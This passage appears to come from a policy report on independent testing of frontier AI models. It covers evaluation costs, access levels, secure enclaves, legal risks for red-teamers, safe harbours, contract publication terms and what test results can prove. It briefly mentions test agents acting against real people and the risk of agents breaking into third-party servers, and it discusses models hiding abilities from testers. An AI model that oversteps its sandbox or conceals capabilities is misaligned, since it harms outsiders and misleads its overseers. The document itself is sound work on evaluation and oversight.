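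Evaluators can save some of this money. UK AISI's free tool optstop ends a series of attempts once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it cut 57% to 97% of planned attempts on public question sets and others like them, without changing the scores. It can cut much less from a cyber test with five attempts per task, and it needs more data when success falls below 1%, which is where a dangerous ability may first appear. Cheap runs can also serve as a first look. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But the new tasks a new model would unlock, which a public evaluator most needs to know about, were hard to predict.

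### What it costs to involve people

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside human scores on the same tasks. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, compares models with 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. If every attempt took the full eight hours, the expert time would cost $56,800 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. Hugging Face puts the computing for one pass through the same tasks at $140 to $840. But the human baseline is paid for once and can be reused for every later model until the tasks go out of date. Human baselines are harder to justify for long tasks. At the same hourly rate, having five experts attempt The Last Ones, which UK AISI estimates would take each of them 20 hours, would cost $10,000 for one task.

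Uplift studies cost more again. Published prices are hard to find, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose 20% of people can complete a laboratory planning task with internet search alone, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 40% among those who also have the model. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

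where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. That gives about 80 people per group, or 160 in all. If each works for 20 hours at $50 an hour, the participants alone cost $160,000. Detecting a rise to only 30% takes about 290 people per group and costs $580,000. Supervision, ethics review and any laboratory space come on top. Unlike a human baseline, much of this work has to start again with each new model, so an evaluator will probably run such studies only on models that cheaper tests have already flagged.

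### A common format for results

Hugging Face attributes part of the expense to duplication. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model, because the earlier results were published only as a number in a PDF. A second team could reuse a result if it knew exactly how the first team got it.

The EvalEval Coalition, a research group, has built a format for recording evaluation results called Every Eval Ever. It records who ran a test, on which model and with what settings. Logs from Inspect and other programs can be converted into it. Evaluation Cards turn these records into pages that people can read and compare, and trace each score to its source. For example, they trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" to its accuracy on one part of a 500-question version of that test.

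*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) applied its system to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that another team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that nobody has yet converted, but the disagreements between scores are harder to explain.

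Reuel and colleagues mainly check settings such as the prompt, the randomness of the model's replies and the maximum length of a reply. These don't include the total budget for an agent's run, but in UK AISI's cyber tests the result was 2 hours or 14 hours depending on that budget. Anyone who adopts the format for dangerous-capability tests should require the budget to be stated, though they could still keep the tasks unpublished.

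### Test data that developers have not seen

NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July, a platform for tests whose questions stay secret. Organisations give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment and publishes the scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a leaderboard. Because the data never becomes public, a developer cannot train a model on it, deliberately or by accident.

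NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three tests that AITE opened with. Models have to interpret images for controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons) in 641 trials, check variants in human genomes in 10,000 trials, and recognise public safety events in pictures in 3,000 trials. At launch, NIST had results from only one example model. It plans to expand AITE in four phases towards hundreds of tests. It has set no dates for the phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

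None of the three tests concerns a dangerous ability, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. The useful part for frontier AI is the arrangement, in which a neutral host holds one party's data and another party's model. A developer that submits repeatedly may still learn about the hidden data from changes in its scores, so even a secret test needs new questions from time to time.

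### Levels of access to a model

A tester with good tasks and plenty of computing power can still learn little if the developer allows it only a few days of access through a chat window. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). Each level combines access to the model with information about it, such as its training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results.

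| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, minimal information | Whether prompting brings out a dangerous ability or gets past the safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some of the model's internal values, substantial information | How likely particular answers are, and where the developer's own tests have gaps | A significant jump in ability |
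| AL3, "white-box" | Full internals, further training, comprehensive information | Whether the model has abilities that prompting does not reveal | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

A tester with grey-box access may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each next token. These can replace some of the repeated attempts in the cost example. If a model gives a dangerous short answer one time in a hundred, the tester can work out that rate from the probabilities instead of asking hundreds of times. This works much less well for a long cyberattack, where success depends on thousands of choices.

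White-box access lets a tester inspect a model's internal activity or train it further. Further training can show whether a model that refuses a task still has an ability that an attacker could recover. This matters most when the developer will release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or when they might be stolen.

The names in this scheme can mislead, because a tester can have a version of the model without safeguards, or read its written reasoning, and still have only black-box access. UK AISI's tests with the cyber filters off would count as black-box in that respect, though they reveal far more than testing through a public chat window would.

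Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest testing periods they consider exceed 20 working days. A tester with full access to a model's internals for four days may learn less than one with ordinary access for a month, because four days leaves no time to fix a faulty task and rerun it. An evaluator negotiating access should therefore ask about the model, the information and the time separately, instead of accepting a single level of access.

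Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The code does not specify what access each standard requires, so a developer could read it differently.

### How each side keeps its secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Testers can work out parts of a model's design from its log-probabilities, and a tester who knows how the safeguards fail could leak a way to get past them. Testers also need to keep their questions secret. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question and could train its next model on the test. A biology question might also reveal what a government considers dangerous.

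Most of the available protections are ordinary. A developer can give testers temporary accounts, record what they do, and let them use some internal values through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. It can let them read the most sensitive documents in a reading room at its offices. AITE places a host between developers and testers, and NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to set out shared rules for such access. Google supported the project, so testers should check whether the rules protect their secrets as carefully as a developer's.

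A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot read, could reduce how much the developer and the tester have to trust each other. Each checks that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. The developer then loads the encrypted model, the tester loads the encrypted tasks, and only the agreed results come out. A zero-knowledge proof is more limited, but can show that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before anyone can depend on them at scale. Current enclaves also require everyone to be online at the same time.

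If an enclave releases only a score, the tester can't read the transcripts to find out whether the model cheated or a tool broke. Releasing the transcripts to the tester alone would solve this, but they may contain what the developer wanted to hide. The two sides could agree on a program that searches the transcripts inside the enclave and releases only its findings, but they would then depend on that program to notice every kind of fault. For now, a tester that sends private tasks to a developer's servers relies mainly on a contract that forbids the developer to keep the tasks or train on them. The tester should assume it may have to replace any task it has sent.

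## What must lawyers clear before a test can run?

A contract can protect a tester's private tasks, but the tester also needs permission to run them. The developer can give much of that permission because it set many of the rules that apply. It cannot waive laws that protect study participants, outsiders or national security. The table lists the main risks in roughly the order a tester meets them, and relies mostly on US law because many leading developers are American.

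| Legal risk | Who bears it | What removes or reduces it | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of service | The account holder | Written permission that overrides the terms | Same position, unless they have their own agreement |
| Unauthorised access to a computer | The tester and their employer | Permission from the owner of every system within reach | Exemptions for police and intelligence work, which may not cover a testing institute |
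| Bypassing a technical protection | The tester and their employer | A promise not to sue, or an official exemption | Exempt for some investigative and security work |
| Harming participants or misusing personal data | The organisation running the study | Ethics review, consent, limits on data | Federal ethics rules bind US agencies and research they fund |
| Creating or holding illegal material | The individual, who may face prosecution | Legal authorisation, which a developer cannot give | Need legal authority too |
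| Sharing controlled technology or nuclear secrets | The individual and their employer | A licence, a clearance, or leaving the material out | Cleared staff can handle secrets in approved facilities |
| Breaching confidentiality | Whoever signed the agreement | Narrow definitions and a right to publish | US officials who leak trade secrets can face prosecution |
| Publishing a wrong finding | The publisher | Liability limits, insurance, checks before release | The US government is largely immune from libel and misrepresentation claims |

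### What a developer can permit

Developers' terms of service usually forbid what safety testers want to do, such as getting past a model's safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined seven companies' policies and reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Most of the other evidence comes from conversations with researchers. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, those conversations missed anyone the rules had deterred from starting, so they cannot show how common the problem was.

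A lawsuit is less likely than a suspension but would cost far more. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and the computer's owner can sue. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

The risk of prosecution has fallen since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not break the CFAA merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. A year later the Justice Department said it would stop charging people for good-faith security research, a policy that CyberScoop describes as a model for newer efforts to protect AI research. But companies can still sue, and a test for biased answers may not count as security research. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, passed in 1990,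 included no defence for good-faith research.

A developer can authorise access only to its own computers. If an AI agent leaves the test and breaks into somebody else's server, the developer's permission is no defence. This is a practical concern because UK AISI's agents acted against real people in the incident it disclosed in August 2026. At the end of that month, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The CFAA exempts authorised law enforcement and intelligence work, but the Commerce Department's testing centre is neither a police force nor an intelligence agency. A government tester therefore has the same reason as a private one to list the systems in scope and block the agent from reaching any others.

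Another US law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the US Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions. In October 2024 it supported renewing the exemption for security research, but rejected a new one for research into bias and other untrustworthy behaviour in generative AI. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not solve them. An exemption would indeed not restore a suspended account, but the decision left these researchers without the assurance that security researchers have. The next exemptions are due in October 2027.

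### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to remove these risks with two public commitments, open to anyone who followed the rules. In the legal commitment, a developer would promise to treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, waive any terms of service that forbade it, and bring no copyright claims over bypassed protections. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith, but would not have to pay for the defence.

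Under the technical commitment, developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, offer an independent review of research proposals, and reinstate accounts they had suspended by mistake. They could not refuse research on the grounds that it might hurt the company. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also stop testing if they came across other people's private data.

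Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but reserved for themselves the decision about whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Those terms give little reassurance to a researcher about to publish a result that embarrasses the company.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also supported the idea. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous.

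Progress since then has mostly been voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard authorisation that organisations can adopt for good-faith AI research. This fills a gap in older policies such as IBM's (2025), which covers only security flaws. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI has also opened a separate public channel for reporting safety and abuse problems, but a channel does not by itself protect the researchers who report through it.

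Invited testers can get protection in their contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a safe harbour clause that lists the protected activities and the circumstances that would end protection. It also recommends agreeing in advance what happens if a court demands confidential information. Such a clause can be more precise than a public promise, but it doesn't protect testers who weren't invited.

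Legislators have paid more attention to licensed evaluators than to outsiders. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists eight US laws and bills on independent verification or auditing of AI. It mentions immunity for evaluators in only one, the draft Great American AI Act, which would protect licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. California has created a voluntary designation for IVOs and will require AI auditors to register by 2029. For independent researchers with ordinary accounts, the 2024 proposal is still largely a request to developers.

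### Could bad actors claim the protection?

Developers mainly object that an attacker could pose as a researcher. Someone might ask a model for help with a weapon, then claim the request was a safety test after the developer closes their account.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court or reviewer would judge afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. Brundage and colleagues also reject blanket immunity and would make testers show that they had met the conditions for protection. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and refers people who disagree about good faith to common practice in security research. Strict terms of service can also deter honest researchers more than attackers, who have less reason to care about them.

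These replies work well for lawsuits, because a company loses little by waiting to see how a researcher behaved. They work less well for access to dangerous answers, because the user already has the information by the time anyone reviews the case. Longpre and colleagues accept that exemptions from moderation may need advance review, and suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers and take responsibility for misuse under their access keys. Developers could reasonably promise not to sue any good-faith tester, but give models without safeguards only to people such a body has vetted. Developers should not choose all the vetting bodies, or critics may find it hard to get approval.

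### What a developer cannot permit

An uplift study needs people to use the model, and those participants have rights. US federal ethics rules apply to research that participating agencies conduct or fund, so a privately funded non-profit may not have to follow them. It should still get an independent ethics review, since participants could be injured in a laboratory or learn something they should not. Privacy law also applies if testers collect personal data or read real users' conversations. The simplest precaution is to limit the personal data in study records, for example by identifying participants by number and keeping their names in a separate file.

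Some outputs are illegal whatever the tester's purpose. The clearest case is child sexual abuse imagery, which can be a crime to generate or possess. A developer's safe harbour covers civil claims the developer might bring, so it cannot protect the tester from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for this kind of testing.

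The UK government proposed such a protection in November 2025, in an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would designate AI developers and child-protection organisations as authorised testers, who could then check, without committing an offence, whether a model can produce the imagery. Before starting, a tester needs to confirm that the provision is in force and that it has been designated. Without a designation, it should leave out prompts for the imagery and examine the developer's filters and training-data checks instead.

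Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the United States. Public information is generally exempt, and so is much research that scientists are free to publish. But a tester may weaken its claim to the research exemption if it gives a developer broad power to block publication, so a lawyer should check the publication clause and the export rules together.

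Nuclear weapons research has stricter rules. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design can be secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never saw a classified document. A private tester could therefore face legal trouble if a model combined public facts into new design information. This is a good reason to leave such tests to cleared government staff, who can lawfully store the answers.

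### Who controls publication?

A lawful test can still produce a result that the tester may not publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who had to get written approval before publishing. The contracts treated an unreleased model's outputs, and any work testers produced by using it, as OpenAI's confidential information. A model counted as unreleased if it was not available to the public by the planned publication date.

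A tester who helped persuade OpenAI never to release a model might therefore need OpenAI's approval indefinitely to explain why it was not released. One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, but readers cannot tell how many reports it did not approve.

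The terms at Anthropic have changed more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, under new terms. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified.

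The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had far more redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the missing evidence. It also wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which sounds much broader than the categories in the announcement. The assessment may have had its own terms, but anyone copying the arrangement should find out which wording was in the contract.

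The lack of redactions in the earlier review doesn't show that it was more independent, because that review used only an internal report, while the later team saw much more that Anthropic wanted to protect. It is more useful to ask whether readers can tell what is missing and how much it matters.

OpenAI began its own programme in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access during the six-week pilot, though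 Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This means people other than the managers involved see the findings, but it does not send them to a regulator or the public.

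Apollo Research negotiated a different protection. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

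Even under good contract terms, a tester depends on the developer, which can honor the contract but decline to sign another if it dislikes the report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR sent companies a draft a week before publication for notice, not approval. But it had also offered them a "silent exit option", and it acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the process.

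Lawyers can find the difficult clauses by comparing what each side needs with what the other wants to keep private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) expresses this with sets. The two sides have a privacy problem if what the model's owner wants to keep private (*P*ₘ) overlaps with what the evaluator needs from the owner (*R*ₑ), so that *P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ is not empty. The problem is mutual if what the evaluator wants to keep private (*P*ₑ) also overlaps with what the owner needs from the evaluator (*R*ₘ), so that *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ is not empty either.

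Each piece of information that an evaluator needs but a developer may want to withhold requires its own rule. For example, an evaluator must know that the model it tested is the one on sale, while the developer may not want to reveal how versions differ. Giving each version an arbitrary identification number can confirm the match without revealing the differences. For disputes that the parties cannot settle, Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral arbitrator with binding authority, which no tester can create by itself.

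### Wrong findings and leaks

A tester could face a defamation claim from a developer if it wrongly calls the developer's model dangerous, or a negligence claim from a customer who relied on the report if it wrongly calls the model safe. A contract can limit the developer's claims but may not bind a customer who never signed it. The report should therefore state which version the tester examined, for what use, and what it could not check. Kalkar and colleagues would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a tester who lacks access is not pushed towards a verdict it cannot support.

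The draft Great American AI Act would go further and protect licensed IVOs even from claims over careless work. This immunity might attract evaluators to a risky job, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. If Congress adopts it, the licensing body will need to punish poor work in other ways, such as suspending licences.

Leaks can cause harm even when the finding is right. METR disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A contract should state what security the tester must maintain. It should also cap the tester's liability if attackers get through anyway,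 because the damages for one stolen secret could exceed a small non-profit's assets.

### A biology test from start to finish

Suppose a non-profit wants to know whether a new model helps beginners plan and troubleshoot ordinary laboratory work. Its lawyer would first ask whether the non-profit can test this with harmless tasks. Such tasks would avoid most of the export and secrecy problems and teach participants nothing dangerous. An outside biosafety expert should check the tasks, because a lawyer may not recognise a hazardous one.

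The non-profit then reads the developer's terms. These may allow ordinary questions, but the non-profit also wants to test a version with fewer safeguards, which requires an agreement. The agreement names the accounts, model versions, methods and dates. The developer treats the testing as authorised, promises not to sue over it, and agrees not to keep the questions or train on them. The model can use software inside a sandbox, but has no internet connection and cannot order supplies.

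At the same time, an ethics board reviews the study. The non-profit recruits 160 participants, who learn what the study involves, agree to keep the tasks private, and can leave without losing the pay they have earned. Any practical work takes place in a laboratory with its own safety approval. Contract talks and ethics review can each take weeks, possibly longer than the testing period, so the non-profit must finish both before the model arrives.

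A participant might still get an answer that looks hazardous during the test. The staff then stop that session, restrict access to the transcript, and tell the developer and a public body named in the agreement. They do not email the answer to colleagues for a second opinion. If the agreement allowed the non-profit to contact only the developer, the non-profit could have to either break the agreement or stay silent.

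Before publication, the developer gets a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors and request redactions on agreed grounds. The biosafety expert separately checks whether the report would help someone do harm. The non-profit then publishes the success rates, the uncertainty, the model version and the conditions of access, and keeps the tasks private. If the developer had refused an agreement, the non-profit could still have tested the public version within the terms of use, but it would have learned less about what the model can do without safeguards.

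### What a shared legal service would provide

Small evaluators should not have to negotiate all of this from scratch. METR hired a law firm to structure and negotiate the agreements for its risk assessments of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI (Neal & Leroy, 2026). The firm's announcement gives no fee, but a hypothetical calculation shows how a shared template could save money. If ten evaluators each negotiate with four developers, they need 40 agreements. At 40 hours per agreement and $600 an hour, the evaluators' legal fees come to $960,000. If a template takes 200 hours to write and cuts each negotiation to ten hours, the total falls to $360,000.

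Some material for a template contract already exists. HackerOne's authorisation could serve for public testing, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Template contracts should leave prices blank, partly because competitors that agree on fees may break competition law. Templates also need updating, because a clause written for a chatbot may not cover an agent that can reach other people's computers.

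A service would also need lawyers on call. Two staff lawyers and a contracts manager would cost about $1.05 million a year at IFP's rate per staff member. They could handle routine questions and hire specialists for export law or a court case. Two evaluators' interests may conflict, so the service should be able to refer one of them to an outside law firm.

Insurance could cover mistakes in a report, libel claims and the cost of a data breach, though often under separate policies. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insured evaluators still need permission to test, particularly where a test might be a crime. A group policy may be cheaper, but members should check whether one large claim could use up everyone's cover.

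A defence fund would help people whom insurers will not cover, or who cannot pay a lawyer while they wait for an insurer to decide. Security researchers have had such a fund since 2023, with initial money from Google. The fund should size its reserve more for bad years than for average ones. If 50 testers each had a 1% yearly chance of a lawsuit that cost $1 million to defend, the average cost would be $500,000 a year. But about 9% of years would bring two or more lawsuits, and a $1 million reserve would run short. A $2 million reserve would run short in about 1.4% of years.

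The fund's donors should have no say in which cases it takes. A tester is most likely to need help against a developer, and developers are also among the most likely donors.

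## What can a test result prove, and when can the law rely on it?

When a model breaks into a practice network, the evaluator has shown that this version can do so under those conditions. The evaluator learns less from a failure, because the testers may not have drawn out an ability the model has. The difference between what testers got a model to do and what it could have done is called the elicitation gap.

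Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose officials put the chance that a new model has a dangerous ability at 30%. Their test finds the ability 70% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 2% of the time when it is not. By Bayes' rule, if the model passes the test, the chance that it has the ability rises to

(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 94%

If the model fails, the chance falls to

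(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 12%

Now suppose weak elicitation means the test finds only 30% of real abilities. If the test finds the ability, the chance that the model has it still rises to 87%. If the test doesn't find it, the chance falls only from 30% to 23%, so the officials learn almost nothing from a reassuring result. Nobody knows the detection rate of most AI tests. An evaluator could estimate it by training a model to hide an ability and checking how often a second team finds it.

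### Validity, repeatability and changes of version

A test is valid if it measures what the report claims it measures. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a tester can apply a method perfectly and still reach a conclusion the method cannot support. In other fields, regulators ask for evidence about the method itself. US nuclear guidance, for example, has engineers compare computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. Such evidence is much harder to get for the worst AI risks, because nobody can stage a real attack on a power grid to see whether a cyber range (a simulated network) predicted the result. Kalkar and colleagues would have a standards body separate the questions evaluators can already answer reliably from those they cannot, and add legal duties as methods improve. The drawback is that legal duties would probably come last for the dangers people worry about most.

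A result is repeatable if a second team using the same model and settings would also get it, allowing for chance variation. Checking this usually takes many runs, since a few can easily miss a rare success.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a specific version, use and setting, so that no one could treat a good result for one model as evidence for a whole product line.

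Taken strictly, this would cancel a finding after every minor update, and no evaluator could keep up. Evaluators could instead screen updates with the same cheap tests they use to screen new models, and run a full evaluation only if the scores change or the developer has changed something important, such as the safeguards.

### Who should have to prove what?

Some campaigners against superintelligence object to testing regimes altogether. They argue that these regimes let a company carry on until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. Given that uncertainty, the campaigners think a company should have to prove its work is safe, and stop if it can't. They also complain that evaluation takes money and talent that could have gone into passing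 a law that requires this proof.

The weakness of negative results supports their case. UK AISI says that it does not aim to declare any system "safe". In the example above, a model that tested negative still had a 12% chance of having the dangerous ability. Given that same result, the model goes on sale if the public has to prove danger, whereas a developer who has to prove safety must keep it in the laboratory until somebody lowers that chance.

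Defenders of evaluation reply that most products are legal until legislators restrict them, so somebody has to persuade legislators, and test results help. US drug law changed in this way. A 1938 law required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. A 1962 law also required them to show that the drugs worked and to wait for approval. Both laws followed disasters, and the second gave more power to an agency that already existed. A legislature will likewise find it easier to restrict AI if competent testers are already at work.

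A second reply is that developers who had to prove safety would still need tests, and the government would still need people able to check those tests. This seems logically right to me, but it does not answer one of the critics' worries. Until the law requires such proof, a report that a model "cannot yet" do something may make officials complacent. Evaluators can reduce that risk by stating how large a danger their test would have missed.

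The two positions can also be combined. The public could bear the burden of showing that a model has a dangerous ability, something tests do well. Once a test has shown it, the developer would have to prove that its safeguards are good enough.

### What a regulator or court would need to see

Anyone who takes legal action over a test result has to know which version the tester examined, how the tester examined it and with what access, and what the tester could not check. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record of this information. An audit card covers six features of an evaluation, and for each one the tester should justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations.

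Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They gave each feature a 2 if the report covered it comprehensively, 1 if minimally and 0 if not at all.

| Feature | What the report should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and goal, and what would make the finding obsolete | 1.25 |
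| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Access to the model, computing power, time and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to request a correction | 1.10 |

The two lowest scores are for access and integrity, which a hostile lawyer would ask about early. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about how the testers were chosen or paid. Readers can often guess the answers when a developer reports on its own model, but all seven reports from UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research also scored zero on integrity. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a low score does not mean that the test was bad. Disclosure has since improved, as the 2026 reports by METR and Transluce show.

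Audit cards record what a tester did. Brundage and colleagues also want a short label for how far to trust the conclusion, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

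If they are right, no audit available today can rule out that the developer misled the auditor. That limits what a court should infer from a clean report. It matters less for a report that finds problems, since a company has little reason to fake evidence against itself.

The law also needs a way to establish who is qualified to test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take, with some test cases hidden among real ones so that evaluators do not know which are tests. Evaluators would need to recertify periodically. A separate body would approve organisations for particular kinds of work, so that a specialist in AI classroom tutors would not automatically be approved to assess cyberattacks. This body would also inspect a sample of finished evaluations, chosen partly at random, and could withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues similarly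 propose tiered accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

Kalkar and colleagues say that the AI field does not yet have criteria for certifying evaluators or institutions to apply them. Few people could write the criteria, and many of them have worked for AI companies or have social or professional ties to people at those companies.

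Finally, the developer needs a chance to contest the finding. Both proposals let companies correct factual errors without giving them control over the conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues would send technical disputes to a panel that had no part in the original test, and keep unresolved disputes visible in the record. After the developer fixes a problem, the tester would retest and also check for new faults the fix may have caused.

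Courts have their own rules for scientific evidence. A US federal judge deciding whether to admit an expert's method can ask whether others can test it, whether it has a known error rate, and whether specialists accept it. Illinois courts ask whether a new scientific method has won general acceptance in its field. An error rate would be hard to establish for many AI evaluations, and specialists might not yet accept a method invented a few months before the trial.

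### What European law requires

Of the laws in force, the EU AI Act has the strongest provisions on testing the model itself. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including through documented adversarial testing. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

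If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. A "concern" is a lower bar than proof of harm, which suits evidence of this kind. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. It must first give the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

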